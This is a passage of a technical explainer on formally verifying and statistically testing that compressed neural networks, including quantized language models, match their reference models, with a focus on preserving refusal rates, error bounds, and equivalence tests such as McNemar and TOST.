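| NeuroDiff, with one new symbol | −1.65 to 1.18 |

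On 49 networks for the same three tasks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

Both tools need networks with matching layers. They can represent a pruned neuron by setting its weights to zero, but they can't compare a teacher with a student of a different shape. Two other approaches can compare networks of different shapes. One is MILPEquiv, by Kleine Büning and colleagues, which encodes both networks and the property as a single mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem. A yes-or-no variable indicates whether each ReLU is on. According to the 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues, MILPEquiv works on small examples, such as two digit-recognition networks with 84 ReLUs in total. It can also find the largest box around an input in which the property holds.

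Teuber and colleagues' method, path enumeration, sends a whole set of inputs through the reference network and splits the set wherever a ReLU switches between on and off. It then sends each piece through the second network and splits it again in the same way. On each final piece, both networks are linear functions of the same input, so the largest difference between their outputs is easy to compute. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the first exact version took about 15 hours for nine examples.

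Path enumeration works especially poorly when one network is a copy of the other with lightly rounded weights. Matching ReLUs in the two networks then switch at almost the same inputs, so splitting the input space at both switching points leaves very thin regions that add work and cause numerical errors. Teuber and colleagues themselves recommend ReluDiff or NeuroDiff for that case.

QEBVerif is specific to quantized networks. It is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and complete, meaning it can settle every case given enough time.

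In 2024, Teuber and colleagues introduced VeryDiff, which uses zonotopes to track the difference between two networks. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a center plus a weighted sum of unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The descriptions of the two networks and of their difference share these unknowns, so a term common to both networks can cancel. The team compared VeryDiff with four other tools on pruned networks, with a limit of two minutes per question.

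| Tool | ACAS Xu, 306 questions: proved / disproved | Digits, 701 questions: proved / disproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 |
| Marabou | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 |
| NNEquiv (path enumeration) | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 / 3 | not run in full |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are leading verifiers for single networks, which here received the two networks merged into one. On the digit questions, a version of VeryDiff that didn't track the difference proved only 23 cases instead of 352.

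VeryDiff found counterexamples for half of the ACAS Xu questions, so removing 5 to 30% of the neurons often changed a score by 0.05 or more somewhere in the box. Each counterexample gives the developer an input to examine. The digit results are less encouraging, because VeryDiff left 287 questions unanswered even though that network has only 200 hidden neurons and lost 5% of them.

Tracking also helps less when the two networks differ more or have more layers. For networks that classify grains of rice, it typically made proofs more than 100 times faster when the weights differed little, but the speedup shrank with heavier pruning and retraining. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for networks with two.

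### How hard the problem is in general

A counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it, but it may be very hard to find. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and it is at least as hard as every other such problem. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Their 2024 paper proved the same for top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to rank the same output first.

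The proof for ε-equivalence uses the problem of deciding whether any input makes a single network's output satisfy certain conditions, which was already known to be NP-complete. A second network combines a copy of the first with an extra part that encodes the conditions. The two networks' outputs differ by ε or more for some input exactly when the answer to the single-network problem is yes. A fast equivalence verifier would therefore also solve that problem fast.

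Unless P = NP, which remains an open problem, no verifier can settle every such question in time polynomial in the size of the networks. Three hundred ReLUs have 2^300 conceivable combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90, though far fewer usually occur in one box. The theorems concern the worst case and don't imply that any particular pair is hard. For example, ReluDiff handles two identical networks trivially. But a method that is fast on the published examples may fail on another network of the same size.

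### Why tracking doesn't help with top-1 equivalence

In Teuber and colleagues' tests, VeryDiff proved that two networks make the same top choice (top-1 equivalence) slightly less often when it tracked the difference between them, even though tight bounds on that difference ought to help. With tracking switched on, it proved equivalence in 885 cases instead of 895 on one set of digit questions, and in 1,401 instead of 1,433 on another. The extra computation took time and contributed almost nothing to the proofs.

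The reason is that some inputs produce near-ties. Suppose tracking shows that compression changes the top score's lead over any other score by at most 0.1. If the reference network's lead is 0.05 for some input, the compressed network's lead could be −0.05, meaning another output now scores higher. Top-1 equivalence must hold for every input in the box, including those with tiny leads. If the verifier checks only inputs with a lead of at least 0.6, the same bound guarantees a lead of at least 0.5 after compression. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit on difference tracking applies however the verifier represents the bounds.

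They therefore propose δ-top-1 equivalence, where δ now stands for a level of confidence and no longer for the tracked difference. The compressed network has to make the same top choice only for inputs on which the reference network gives that choice a probability of at least δ, and δ is at least one half. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores z with the softmax function, which divides e^(z_i) by the sum of e^(z_j) over all outputs j. If output i has a probability of at least δ, then:

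(1 − δ)·e^(z_i) ≥ δ × (sum of e^(z_j) over all other outputs j)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Keeping a single term, dividing and taking logarithms gives, for every other output j:

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

A minimum confidence thus becomes a minimum lead, which is a linear condition that the verifier can use directly.

| Confidence δ | Minimum lead in raw score |
| --- | --- |
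| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 |

A top choice that leads by 2ε stays the same, so a proof with ε = 1 for the raw scores guarantees that the other network keeps every choice the reference network made with at least 90% confidence.

The conversion is exact for two outputs. With more, it also admits some inputs on which the network's confidence is below the threshold. For example, with a 90% threshold and five outputs, an output that leads each of the others by ln 9 has a probability of only 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. The verifier therefore has to prove slightly more than the definition requires. Its proofs are still valid, but some of the counterexamples it finds fall below the threshold, and it has to keep searching.

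Teuber and colleagues tried this on 40 networks that classify jets of particles at CERN, each pruned from an original with 40 to 160 hidden neurons. VeryDiff disproved equivalence in 1,427 of 1,600 cases and proved it in 77, while α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. Pruning had badly damaged many of the networks, cutting accuracy from about 75% to as little as 33%, so the large number of counterexamples is not surprising. The best results covered large boxes at a useful confidence level. For one network that had lost 10% of its neurons, VeryDiff proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the box after ten minutes.

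The tradeoff is that the guarantee leaves out uncertain inputs, whose outputs compression is most likely to change. If a network gives refusing only slightly more probability than answering on some input, a guarantee at δ = 0.9 doesn't cover that input. The property also holds trivially if the reference network is never 90% confident, because it then covers no inputs.

### Reusing an earlier proof

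A developer may already have proved a property of the reference network, for example that it never recommends a left turn in certain situations. The compressed network needs its own proof, but much of the earlier proof may still apply. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) shows how to reuse it after quantization or pruning.

Their verifier searches for an input that violates the property by trying combinations of ReLUs that are on and off. Suppose it finds that no violation is possible when neurons 1 and 2 are off and neuron 3 is on. It then drops these conditions one at a time and may find that neuron 1 being off is enough to rule out a violation. A set of conditions that rules out a violation, and from which none can be dropped, is called a minimal unsat core. The verifier can skip every combination that contains it.

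The verifier first checks each old core against the compressed network's weights. If the core still leads to a contradiction, the verifier skips the whole group of combinations that core covers; otherwise, it searches the group again. This check lets the verifier reuse cores to save time without weakening the proof.

After quantization of the ACAS Xu networks, 17.4% of the old proofs kept all their cores, and another 76.8% kept at least 95% of them. Proofs kept fewer cores after pruning. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections in small digit-recognition networks, only 47.2% of the proofs kept at least 80% of their cores, and 16.7% kept 20% or less. Reusing the old proofs made verification 14.1 times faster on average for the quantized networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones, but it made three of the pruned cases much slower.

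Li and Li measured these speedups against their own plain solver, and they concede that its overall performance may not be satisfactory. The pruned networks had at most 200 hidden neurons. The experiments therefore show that proofs often still hold after light compression, but not that reusing them makes it feasible to verify larger networks.

Earlier work explored the same idea for networks with changed weights. Li and Li describe one such tool, Ivan, which saves the sequence of cuts from the first proof and starts the next proof from it. Other work uses proof templates that adapt to a new network, for specific properties such as resistance to changes in a small patch of an image. Li and Li extend the idea to pruned structures, and their method can still settle every case in principle.

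### Certifying most of a box

All of these proofs fail if the outputs differ too much on even one input, however rare. SimCert, the method of Li and colleagues, instead certifies that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the input box. They call γ a confidence level, but it refers to a share of the box's volume, not to how certain the result is.

SimCert tracks the difference through both networks and ends with two linear functions of the input, one always below the true difference and one always above it. If neither function leaves the range from −ε to ε, the true difference can't leave it either. SimCert then treats the input as random, usually uniform over the box, and bounds how often each line leaves the range. An earlier method, PROVEN, did this for single networks with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the inputs and the slopes. SimCert uses Bernstein's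 inequality, which also takes the variance into account:

P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Z is the random quantity, σ² is its variance, and M is its largest distance from the mean. Compressed networks usually stay close to their originals, so the variance is small and the bound should be tighter.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x, uniform between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The lower line is 0.09x − 0.45 and the upper line is 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this lower bound to 0.236.

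Simple arithmetic gives a much better answer. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, so it always stays in the range. The lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9, which is 22.2% of the interval, so the probability is at least 77.8%. Bernstein's inequality does worse because its upper limit on the probability that the lower line leaves the range is 74.3%, more than three times the true figure. Its limit for the upper line is 2.1%, although that line never leaves the range.

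With thousands of inputs, the exact calculation is much harder, and general inequalities are more useful. Li and colleagues pruned an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 random pixels vary. After 5% pruning, SimCert certified 99.99% of the box of inputs in which each of these pixels could change by up to 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. NeuroDiff certified every input, but only for changes up to 0.310. Across four levels of pruning, leaving 0.01% of the box uncertified extended the certified distance by 9 to 20%.

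Random sampling is a strong alternative to such a certificate. If someone runs both networks on 30,000 random inputs from the box and finds no violation, they can be 95% confident that at least 99.99% of the box is free of violations. This works for networks of any size and requires no access to the weights. SimCert's advantage is that its bound doesn't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

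With both approaches, as with any average, the remaining 0.01% can contain all the inputs that matter for safety, and an attacker will look for them.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Nearly all of these proofs assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Alberti and colleagues point out that actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. A property proved for the exact network may therefore not hold for the program people run.

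A proof that two networks agree in exact arithmetic may not hold when they run in floating point. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(x + 2048) − 2048, for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic both return x, so a verifier could correctly prove that they never differ. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, however, neighboring numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart, so x + 2048 rounds to 2048 for every x in this range. The second network then always returns 0, which differs from the first network's output by 1 when x = 1.

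The order of operations also affects the result. In the same format, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, while (2048 − 2048) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so a proof for one setup may not hold for another. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller than in this contrived example, but a proof has to account for them.

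ReluDiff, the verifier by Paulsen and colleagues, rounds its bounds outward so that errors in its own arithmetic can't make them too narrow. Teuber and colleagues object that this ignores the rounding that happens when the networks themselves run. They found no principled argument for floating-point soundness in any available equivalence verifier, so they left ReluDiff's 16-bit networks out of their tests.

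The gap is most serious for such light quantization. If the compressed network also computes in 16 bits, each operation adds a rounding error about as large, in relative terms, as the weight change that the proof covers. Removing many neurons changes the network much more than rounding in 32-bit arithmetic does.

The proved network can also differ from the running program in ways unrelated to rounding. Alberti and colleagues note that many systems rescale their inputs before the network receives them, a step often missing from the network file. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In 13 of Teuber and colleagues' tests, Marabou returned a false counterexample where all the other tools had proved the networks equivalent.

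A developer could leave room for rounding by proving a smaller ε than the application needs. If the application tolerates a difference of 0.05 and the proof guarantees at most 0.04, that leaves 0.01 for the two programs' combined rounding error. But someone still has to prove that the error stays within that limit on the hardware and software in use, and the equivalence verifiers described here don't prove this.

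## How far proofs reach in language models

The networks in those proofs had at most about ten thousand neurons and took a fixed-length list of numbers as input. A language model has billions of weights and reads and writes text of any length. Researchers have proved error bounds for parts of such models, but none of the work described here proves that a compressed model refuses as reliably as its reference model. The bounds grow too fast from layer to layer and over the course of the reply to give such a proof, and refusal has no formal definition.

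### Growth through the layers

A rounding error in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each may enlarge or shrink it. A proof for all inputs must use the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge an error, called the layer's Lipschitz constant. With a constant of 2 in each of 32 layers, an error could grow by a factor of 2^32, about 4.3 billion. To keep the final error below 0.1, the initial error would have to be below about 2 × 10^−11. Even the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats has relative rounding errors of up to 5 × 10^−4.

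Each layer also adds an error of its own. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a bound for the total and proves it in the proof checker Lean. If compression changes the output of layer i by at most ε_i, and L_j is the constant of layer j, then:

final error ≤ sum over i of ε_i × (product of L_j over all layers j after i)

For three layers with errors of 0.01 and constants of 2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07.

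Real constants are much larger than 2. For five of the 22 layers of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, Andric calculated upper bounds between 160,000 and 600,000. Shrinking one part of layer 15 changed that layer's output by up to 4.26 and the final layer's by up to 42.23, only about ten times as much. If the six later layers each had a constant of 160,000, the theorem would allow the change to grow by a factor of about 10^31.

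One reason for the gap is that errors from different layers partly cancel. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, found this when they rounded the KV cache of a 28-layer model very coarsely. Rounding any single layer's cache did no measurable harm, and the failures they saw came from errors accumulating across layers. A bound computed one layer at a time can't account for any cancellation.

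A proof can't assume that rounding errors will cancel out. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which every error points the same way. A computation starts at 0, adds 1/32 in each of 32 layers, and rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.1 after each addition. Because 1/32 is less than half of 0.1, every result rounds back to 0, although the exact answer is 1. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also add each layer's output to a running total. Carrying the rounding remainder forward to the next step prevents this failure, so the way a program does its arithmetic matters as well as the number of bits.

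Splitting the input region into smaller boxes, which made many otherwise failing proofs succeed for small networks, doesn't help with language models because they have too many possible inputs. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 entries, which allows about 10^207 different 40-token prompts. *QAM-W* (2026) derives a chain from weight errors to layer errors to next-token probabilities, but it doesn't try to bound perplexity from the weight errors, on the grounds that any such bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

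### From one token to a whole reply

Suppose someone had proved a tight bound on how much compression changes next-token probabilities. For a given prompt, let P and Q be the reference and compressed models' probability distributions over whole replies. The probability of any event, including a refusal, can differ between the two models by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

Calculating the distance directly would require going through every possible reply. KL divergence is easier to handle because it adds up over tokens. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. This gives the chain rule:

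KL(P, Q) = sum over positions t of the average KL(p_t, q_t)

Here p_t and q_t are the two models' next-token probabilities at position t, and the average runs over reply beginnings that the reference model writes. If the divergence averages κ per token over n tokens, the total is nκ. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so:

change in refusal probability ≤ √(nκ/2)

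Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured κ for the first token of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 500 TruthfulQA questions. The table applies the formula to 200-token replies, using their figures and three round numbers. FP16 and BF16 are the two common 16-bit formats, and FP8 is an 8-bit format. Divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Case | Divergence per token | Total over 200 tokens | Limit on change in refusal |
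| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round number | 0.01 | 2 | 100 points (no information) |
| Round number | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| Round number | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 1 point |
| FP8 weights vs. 32 bits | 0.0104 | 2.08 | none |
| BF16 vs. 32 bits | 0.0008 | 0.16 | 28 points |
| FP16 vs. 32 bits | 0.0000114 | 0.0023 | 3.4 points |
| BF16, batches of 50 vs. single prompts | 0.00095 | 0.19 | 31 points |

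The four measured rows assume that later tokens diverge as much as the first, which Wu and Xu didn't test. The last row involves no compression. The same weights processed each prompt alone and in a batch of 50, and the most probable first token changed for 1% of the prompts. Even for this change of batch size, the bound can't rule out a 31-point change in refusals, so it is unlikely to certify a 4-bit model.

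The limit in the first row remains too wide to be useful even with the sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the distance to √(1 − e^(−KL)), or 93 percentage points for a divergence of 2. The limits are so wide because they must hold even if every small shift pushes toward answering. Most shifts probably change only the wording, but the divergence includes both kinds without separating them.

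Bounds based on the model's raw scores are even harder to meet. Wu and Xu prove that if no score changes by more than ε, the divergence at a temperature of 1 is at most ε²/2. A limit of 10 percentage points over 200 tokens requires ε to be at most about 0.014 for all 152,064 vocabulary entries at every step. Storing the weights in FP16 already changed the most affected score by 0.033 on average, and FP8 weights changed it by 0.97. Wu and Xu found no violation of their bounds in 7,000 comparisons, but the actual total variation distance averaged about 7% of what the bounds allowed.

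A worst-case condition on probabilities is just as demanding. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) covers two models whose probabilities for a token never differ by more than δ, where the first model gives every token at least probability ℓ. The divergence over n tokens is then at most nδ/(ℓ − δ). With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, ℓ can't exceed 0.0000066. Even if δ were one in a hundred million, the bound on the divergence over 200 tokens would be 0.3, which gives a limit of 39 points.

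The bound also requires the divergence to be measured on the reference model's own replies to harmful prompts, but developers usually measure it on web pages or books.

### A judge in place of a definition

A direct proof that a model refuses harmful requests would need formal definitions of "harmful request" and "refusal" that cover every possible text, and nobody has written either. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a specification can be narrower than its author intended.

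A specification that a model "never gives a harmful answer" does not require it to refuse, so a compressed model could meet it by losing its command of Hindi. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi replies that a judge had labeled non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It found that 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were deflections about language or replies that failed in some other way.

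Someone could instead define safe behavior as whatever a particular judge program accepts. If the judge is a list of keywords, the proof only shows whether those keywords can appear in the model's output. If the judge is a language model, a verifier also has to reason about the judge's billions of weights, and every mistake the judge makes carries over into the proof.

Honesty is even harder to specify, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. The same sentence could be a lie from the reference model and an honest mistake from the compressed one, so no fixed list of dishonest replies would be right for both.

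Language models can translate requirements into formal logic, but not reliably enough to fill this gap. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that models write grammatically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study it covers got the rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Amster and Baker's tool has one model translate the formula back into English and another compare the result with the original requirement. This can catch errors in meaning, but it makes a judge part of the specification process again.

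Proofs of closeness avoid the problem because a limit on total variation distance holds whichever judge is used. This is their main advantage for language models, so the weak numbers in the table matter a great deal.

### Certifying attention while the model runs

Because bounds that hold for all inputs are so loose, some researchers calculate a bound for the input the model is processing. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) does this for the KV cache, which stores a key and a value for each earlier token. In attention, the model compares the current token's query, a list of numbers, with each stored key. It turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the stored values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

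Calver's system stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4 bits on the graphics processor, and keeps 16-bit originals in ordinary memory. The error in one head's output has two parts:

error ≤ 2 × V_max × TV + sum over blocks b of ρ_b × η_b

The first term covers the error from rounding the keys, which changes how much attention each token gets. TV is the total variation distance between the old and new attention weights, and V_max is the largest norm of any value vector. If no score changes by more than Δ, TV is at most tanh(Δ), or about 0.18 for Δ = 0.18. The system lowers this bound by fetching the 16-bit keys of the tokens that appear to receive 99.5% of the attention. If it reaches that target, the first term is about 0.006 × V_max.

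The second term covers the values. The system groups tokens into blocks of 16 and, when it stores the values, records the largest rounding error η_b in each block. It then multiplies this error by the attention ρ_b that the block receives.

When its checks fail, the system first uses more 16-bit keys and values. If the rounded and original keys give, or might give, the most attention to different blocks, it recomputes the head exactly from the originals. As a last resort, it can recompute the whole layer. With texts of about 64,000 tokens, it recomputed 1.2% of head outputs on books and 2.2% on a test of finding facts hidden in long texts. On that test, the same rounding without checks or fallback cut accuracy from 39–66% to 5–10%, depending on text length. With the checks and fallback, accuracy stayed within two points of the original.

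The guarantee covers each attention head at each step, for any prompt, if the stored scales are correct, no number overflows and the originals remain available. It doesn't cover the reply, because even an "exact" recomputation starts from a query and a cache that may already contain errors from earlier layers and tokens. It also doesn't cover the effects of rounding the weights, and both versions in Calver's tests used 8-bit weights.

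In Calver's own results, accuracy at keeping track of variables in texts of about 8,000 tokens fell from 86.3% to 61.3% even though the local guarantee held. Using 16-bit values removed the loss in a follow-up test. The bounds can also be large. Before any fallback, the bound on the key term reached 13.6 at 64,000 tokens. Calver did not log the bounds for the outputs the system returned, but infers that the fallback caught such cases.

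Wei and colleagues report that Calver's worst-case bound authorized no compression at any practical threshold. They therefore base theirs on the error in each stored key. Their first attempt was wrong, although it had passed 32,256 checks. For two tokens with attention weights of one half and score errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the true total variation distance is 0.050, but the formula gave a limit of 0.006. The checks had missed this because they compared averages over many queries. The replacement is:

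TV ≤ (A² − 1) / 2

A is the attention-weighted average of e^c, where c is an upper bound on each token's score error. In the two-token example, A is e^0.1 and the limit is 0.111, which is above the true value. Wei and colleagues tested the new formula in 500,000 adversarial trials and checked their core theorems in Lean.

The bound on total variation distance has two versions. The first holds for any query and any method that rounds keys in place, but at 1 or 2 bits it usually exceeds 1, the largest value that distance can take. The second requires adding controlled random noise before rounding to 8 bits and allows a 1% chance of failure per request. Across three models and three kinds of text, it certified 54% to 81% of steps, compared with 12% to 52% for the worst-case bound on the same quantizer.

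The proof of the second version assumes that the queries don't depend on the rounding noise. This assumption fails in ordinary generation, because each new token depends on attention outputs that already contain the noise. Wei and colleagues found no violations in 1,000 generated requests, which is good evidence but not a proof. That result puts the violation rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

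### Certificates for traced prompts

Andric's BlockCert applies to weights and covers a whole model, but only for very few inputs. It runs a set of prompts through the model, records each layer's inputs and outputs, and runs a substitute for the layer on the same recorded inputs. A certificate records the largest error and identifies the exact files, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The largest TinyLlama test used ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. The certificate covers only those tokens, so another prompt could produce a larger error. But the composition theorem assumes an error limit for every possible input and valid Lipschitz constants. Lean has verified that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that TinyLlama satisfies them. Some of the constants come from proofs that cover only a small region of inputs.

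The substitutes weren't compressed either. Andric copied the original weights into a different program, so the errors came only from differences in arithmetic. After all 22 layers, the two versions differed by up to 2.13 in a single token's activations, but their perplexity differed by no more than 0.0001. The method could also compare a reference layer with a quantized one, but nobody has yet shown how large the certified errors would be.

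### Guarantees for the rounding algorithm

GPTQ, which also goes by the name OPTQ, was in wide use for years before anyone proved how large its errors could be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, supply such a proof. Take one column w of a layer's weight matrix, its quantized version q, and the activations X from the calibration text. Then:

‖Xw − Xq‖ ≤ (δ/2) × √(S + λN)

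The left side is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all calibration tokens. δ is the grid step, S is the sum of the squared activations, N is the number of weights in the column, and λ is a small constant that GPTQ adds for numerical stability. With the usual setting, λN is 1% of S. For a column of 4,096 weights and activations of typical size 1, the bound limits the typical error per token to about 32 grid steps.

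The bound holds for any weights and any calibration text, so it is much more general than a certificate for ten prompts. It also explains some of GPTQ's advantage over plain rounding. In the extreme case where all the inputs to a layer are identical, GPTQ's guarantee is √N times tighter than plain rounding's for N weights, or 64 times tighter for 4,096 weights.

The theorem covers only one layer and only the calibration text. For new text, Zhang and colleagues show that the expected squared error equals the average calibration error plus a term for how far the new activations' statistics differ from those of the calibration activations. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, there is no guarantee that this term is small for them. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes a quantization grid with no largest value, so it doesn't cover weights that a real 4-bit format would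 have to clip.

Even on the calibration text, a limit on the total error allows most of that error to fall on one token, where it could change which output ranks first. Zhang and colleagues construct examples in which GPTQ concentrates its error this way. They also prove a limit on the error at each token that holds with high probability, but the proof is for a variant of GPTQ that rounds up or down at random.

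They also prove bounds for Qronos, a newer algorithm that partly addresses the depth problem. When Qronos rounds a layer, it compares the reference layer's output on the original activations with the quantized layer's output on activations changed by earlier rounding. This lets it correct some inherited errors. The guarantee still covers only one layer's output on calibration text.

### Narrower statements that can be proved

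For a fixed prompt, a developer can exactly compare the original and modified models' probabilities for the first token of the reply. Running each model once gives its full list of probabilities, and the developer can calculate the total variation distance from the two lists. A thousand harmful prompts need only 2,000 runs. If the two models also write identical replies under greedy decoding, every judge will label those replies the same. This comparison is conclusive for those thousand prompts, which makes it a good check on each new release, but it doesn't cover reworded requests.

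Defining refusal by how a reply opens would tighten the token-to-reply bound. If the first ten tokens determine the label, n is 10 instead of 200, and a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the change to 2.2 points instead of 10. At Wu and Xu's figure for FP8 weights, the limit is 23 points, which is loose but still informative. However, a model can open with an apology and then answer anyway, and the proof would not cover anything after the opening.

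*BEAVER* (2025) calculates sound lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's complete reply to a given prompt meets a condition that a program can check. The verifier extends the most probable unfinished replies first. The lower limit is the total probability of replies known to meet the condition, and the upper limit adds the probability of all replies still undecided. The gap between the limits can only shrink as the verifier runs.

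A developer could apply this method to both models. If the probability of meeting the condition is between 90% and 96% for the reference model and between 88% and 93% for the compressed model, compression has lowered it by at most eight percentage points on that prompt. The comparison doesn't require Lipschitz constants or matching layers, so it also works for pruned and distilled models.

The amount of computation depends on how varied the replies are. If a model had two equally likely choices at each step, there would be more than a million possible beginnings after 20 tokens, each with a probability of about one in a million. BEAVER proves that no verifier of this type can avoid the work by exploring the beginnings in a better order. The method therefore works best for short or predictable replies, which may include stock refusals.

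These results hold only for the software that computed the probabilities, and a different batch size can change them. Wu and Xu propose that developers set a separate limit for each kind of prompt and check it before and after release. Their measurements support separate limits. With BF16 weights, the most probable first token changed on 1.8% of all prompts but on 23.1% of those where the top two tokens were nearly tied. If the model breaks the limit for one kind of prompt, the serving system would send those prompts to a more precise version of the model. To do this for harmful requests, the system would first have to recognize them.

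## Testing that a safety rate has not fallen by more than a stated margin

Without a proof, a developer can run both models on a sample of prompts and estimate how far the refusal rate might have fallen on all prompts of that kind. The same method works for any label with two values, such as a true or false answer. It compares one rate at a time, whereas tests on whole output distributions check for any difference in what the models write.

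### Pairing the labels

Suppose both models reply to the same 320 harmful prompts, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal or an answer.

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model refuses | 277 | 11 |
| Reference model answers | 5 | 27 |

The refusal rate fell 1.9 points, from 90.0% to 88.1%. The models agree on 304 of the 320 prompts, so the drop comes entirely from the other 16 (a discordance of 5%), which consist of 11 lost refusals and 5 new ones.

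McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 16 prompts on which the two models disagree. If compression left the true refusal rate unchanged, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Under that assumption, the probability of 11 or more losses in 16 disagreements, called the p-value, is 0.105. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. With 12 losses and 4 gains, the p-value would be 0.038.

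Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this one-sided test for detecting damage from quantization and similar changes. Pairing each prompt's two replies makes the test more sensitive. If the true rates are equal, the standard error of the measured change (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(d/n), where d is the discordance and n the number of prompts, which gives 1.25 points here. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give about 2.5 points and miss many real losses. When Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B with a quantized KV cache and attention, its accuracy had dropped by only 0.79 points over several datasets, but the paired test gave a p-value of 0.000017.

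A model's answers can change even without compression, so a developer should also compare the reference model with itself to get a baseline for discordance.

### Why a non-significant result is not a pass

In the example above, the 90% confidence interval (the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.9. There is no clear evidence of a loss, but reporting only "no significant change in refusals" would omit that a sizable loss is still possible.

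Small samples make a non-significant result almost automatic. If a tester uses only 20 prompts and the compressed model loses four refusals and gains one, the refusal rate has dropped by 15 points, but the p-value is 0.19. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, make the same objection to replication projects that counted two non-significant studies as a success, because small enough samples nearly always produce that outcome. A less sensitive test also makes a non-significant result more likely. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact version of McNemar's test, which gave the p-values above, has considerably less power than some alternatives, so it misses more real differences.

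Medical researchers have long mistaken a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with an equivalence boundary set in advance.

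Singh's collection of 1,707 published comparisons shows how much the distinction between no significant difference and equivalence matters for compressed models. Of the 309 comparisons involving newer quantized versions of Llama-3.1, only 6.1% showed a significant difference, but only 17.2% passed a test for equivalence within two points. In 77.7%, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. The comparisons used capability benchmarks, and safety tests often use fewer prompts.

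### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that a change is small, a tester has to set a margin, m, before the test, equal to the smallest change that would matter. Let Δ be the reference model's true refusal rate minus the compressed model's, so that a positive Δ means the compressed model refuses less often.

| Test | What the data must rule out | How it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | Δ ≥ m, and also Δ ≤ −m | The whole 90% interval lies between −m and m |
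| Non-inferiority | Δ ≥ m | The upper end of the 90% interval lies below m |

The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a widely used primer on it. TOST tests two hypotheses, that the rate has fallen by at least m and that it has risen by at least m, and the model passes only if both are rejected at the 5% level. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% risk of error. A non-inferiority test tests only the first hypothesis, that the rate has fallen by at least m.

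The example fails both tests at a margin of two points because its interval extends to a loss of 3.9. It would pass a non-inferiority test at four points. A statistically significant change can also pass, since a drop of 0.79 points that is almost certainly real may be well within a two-point margin.

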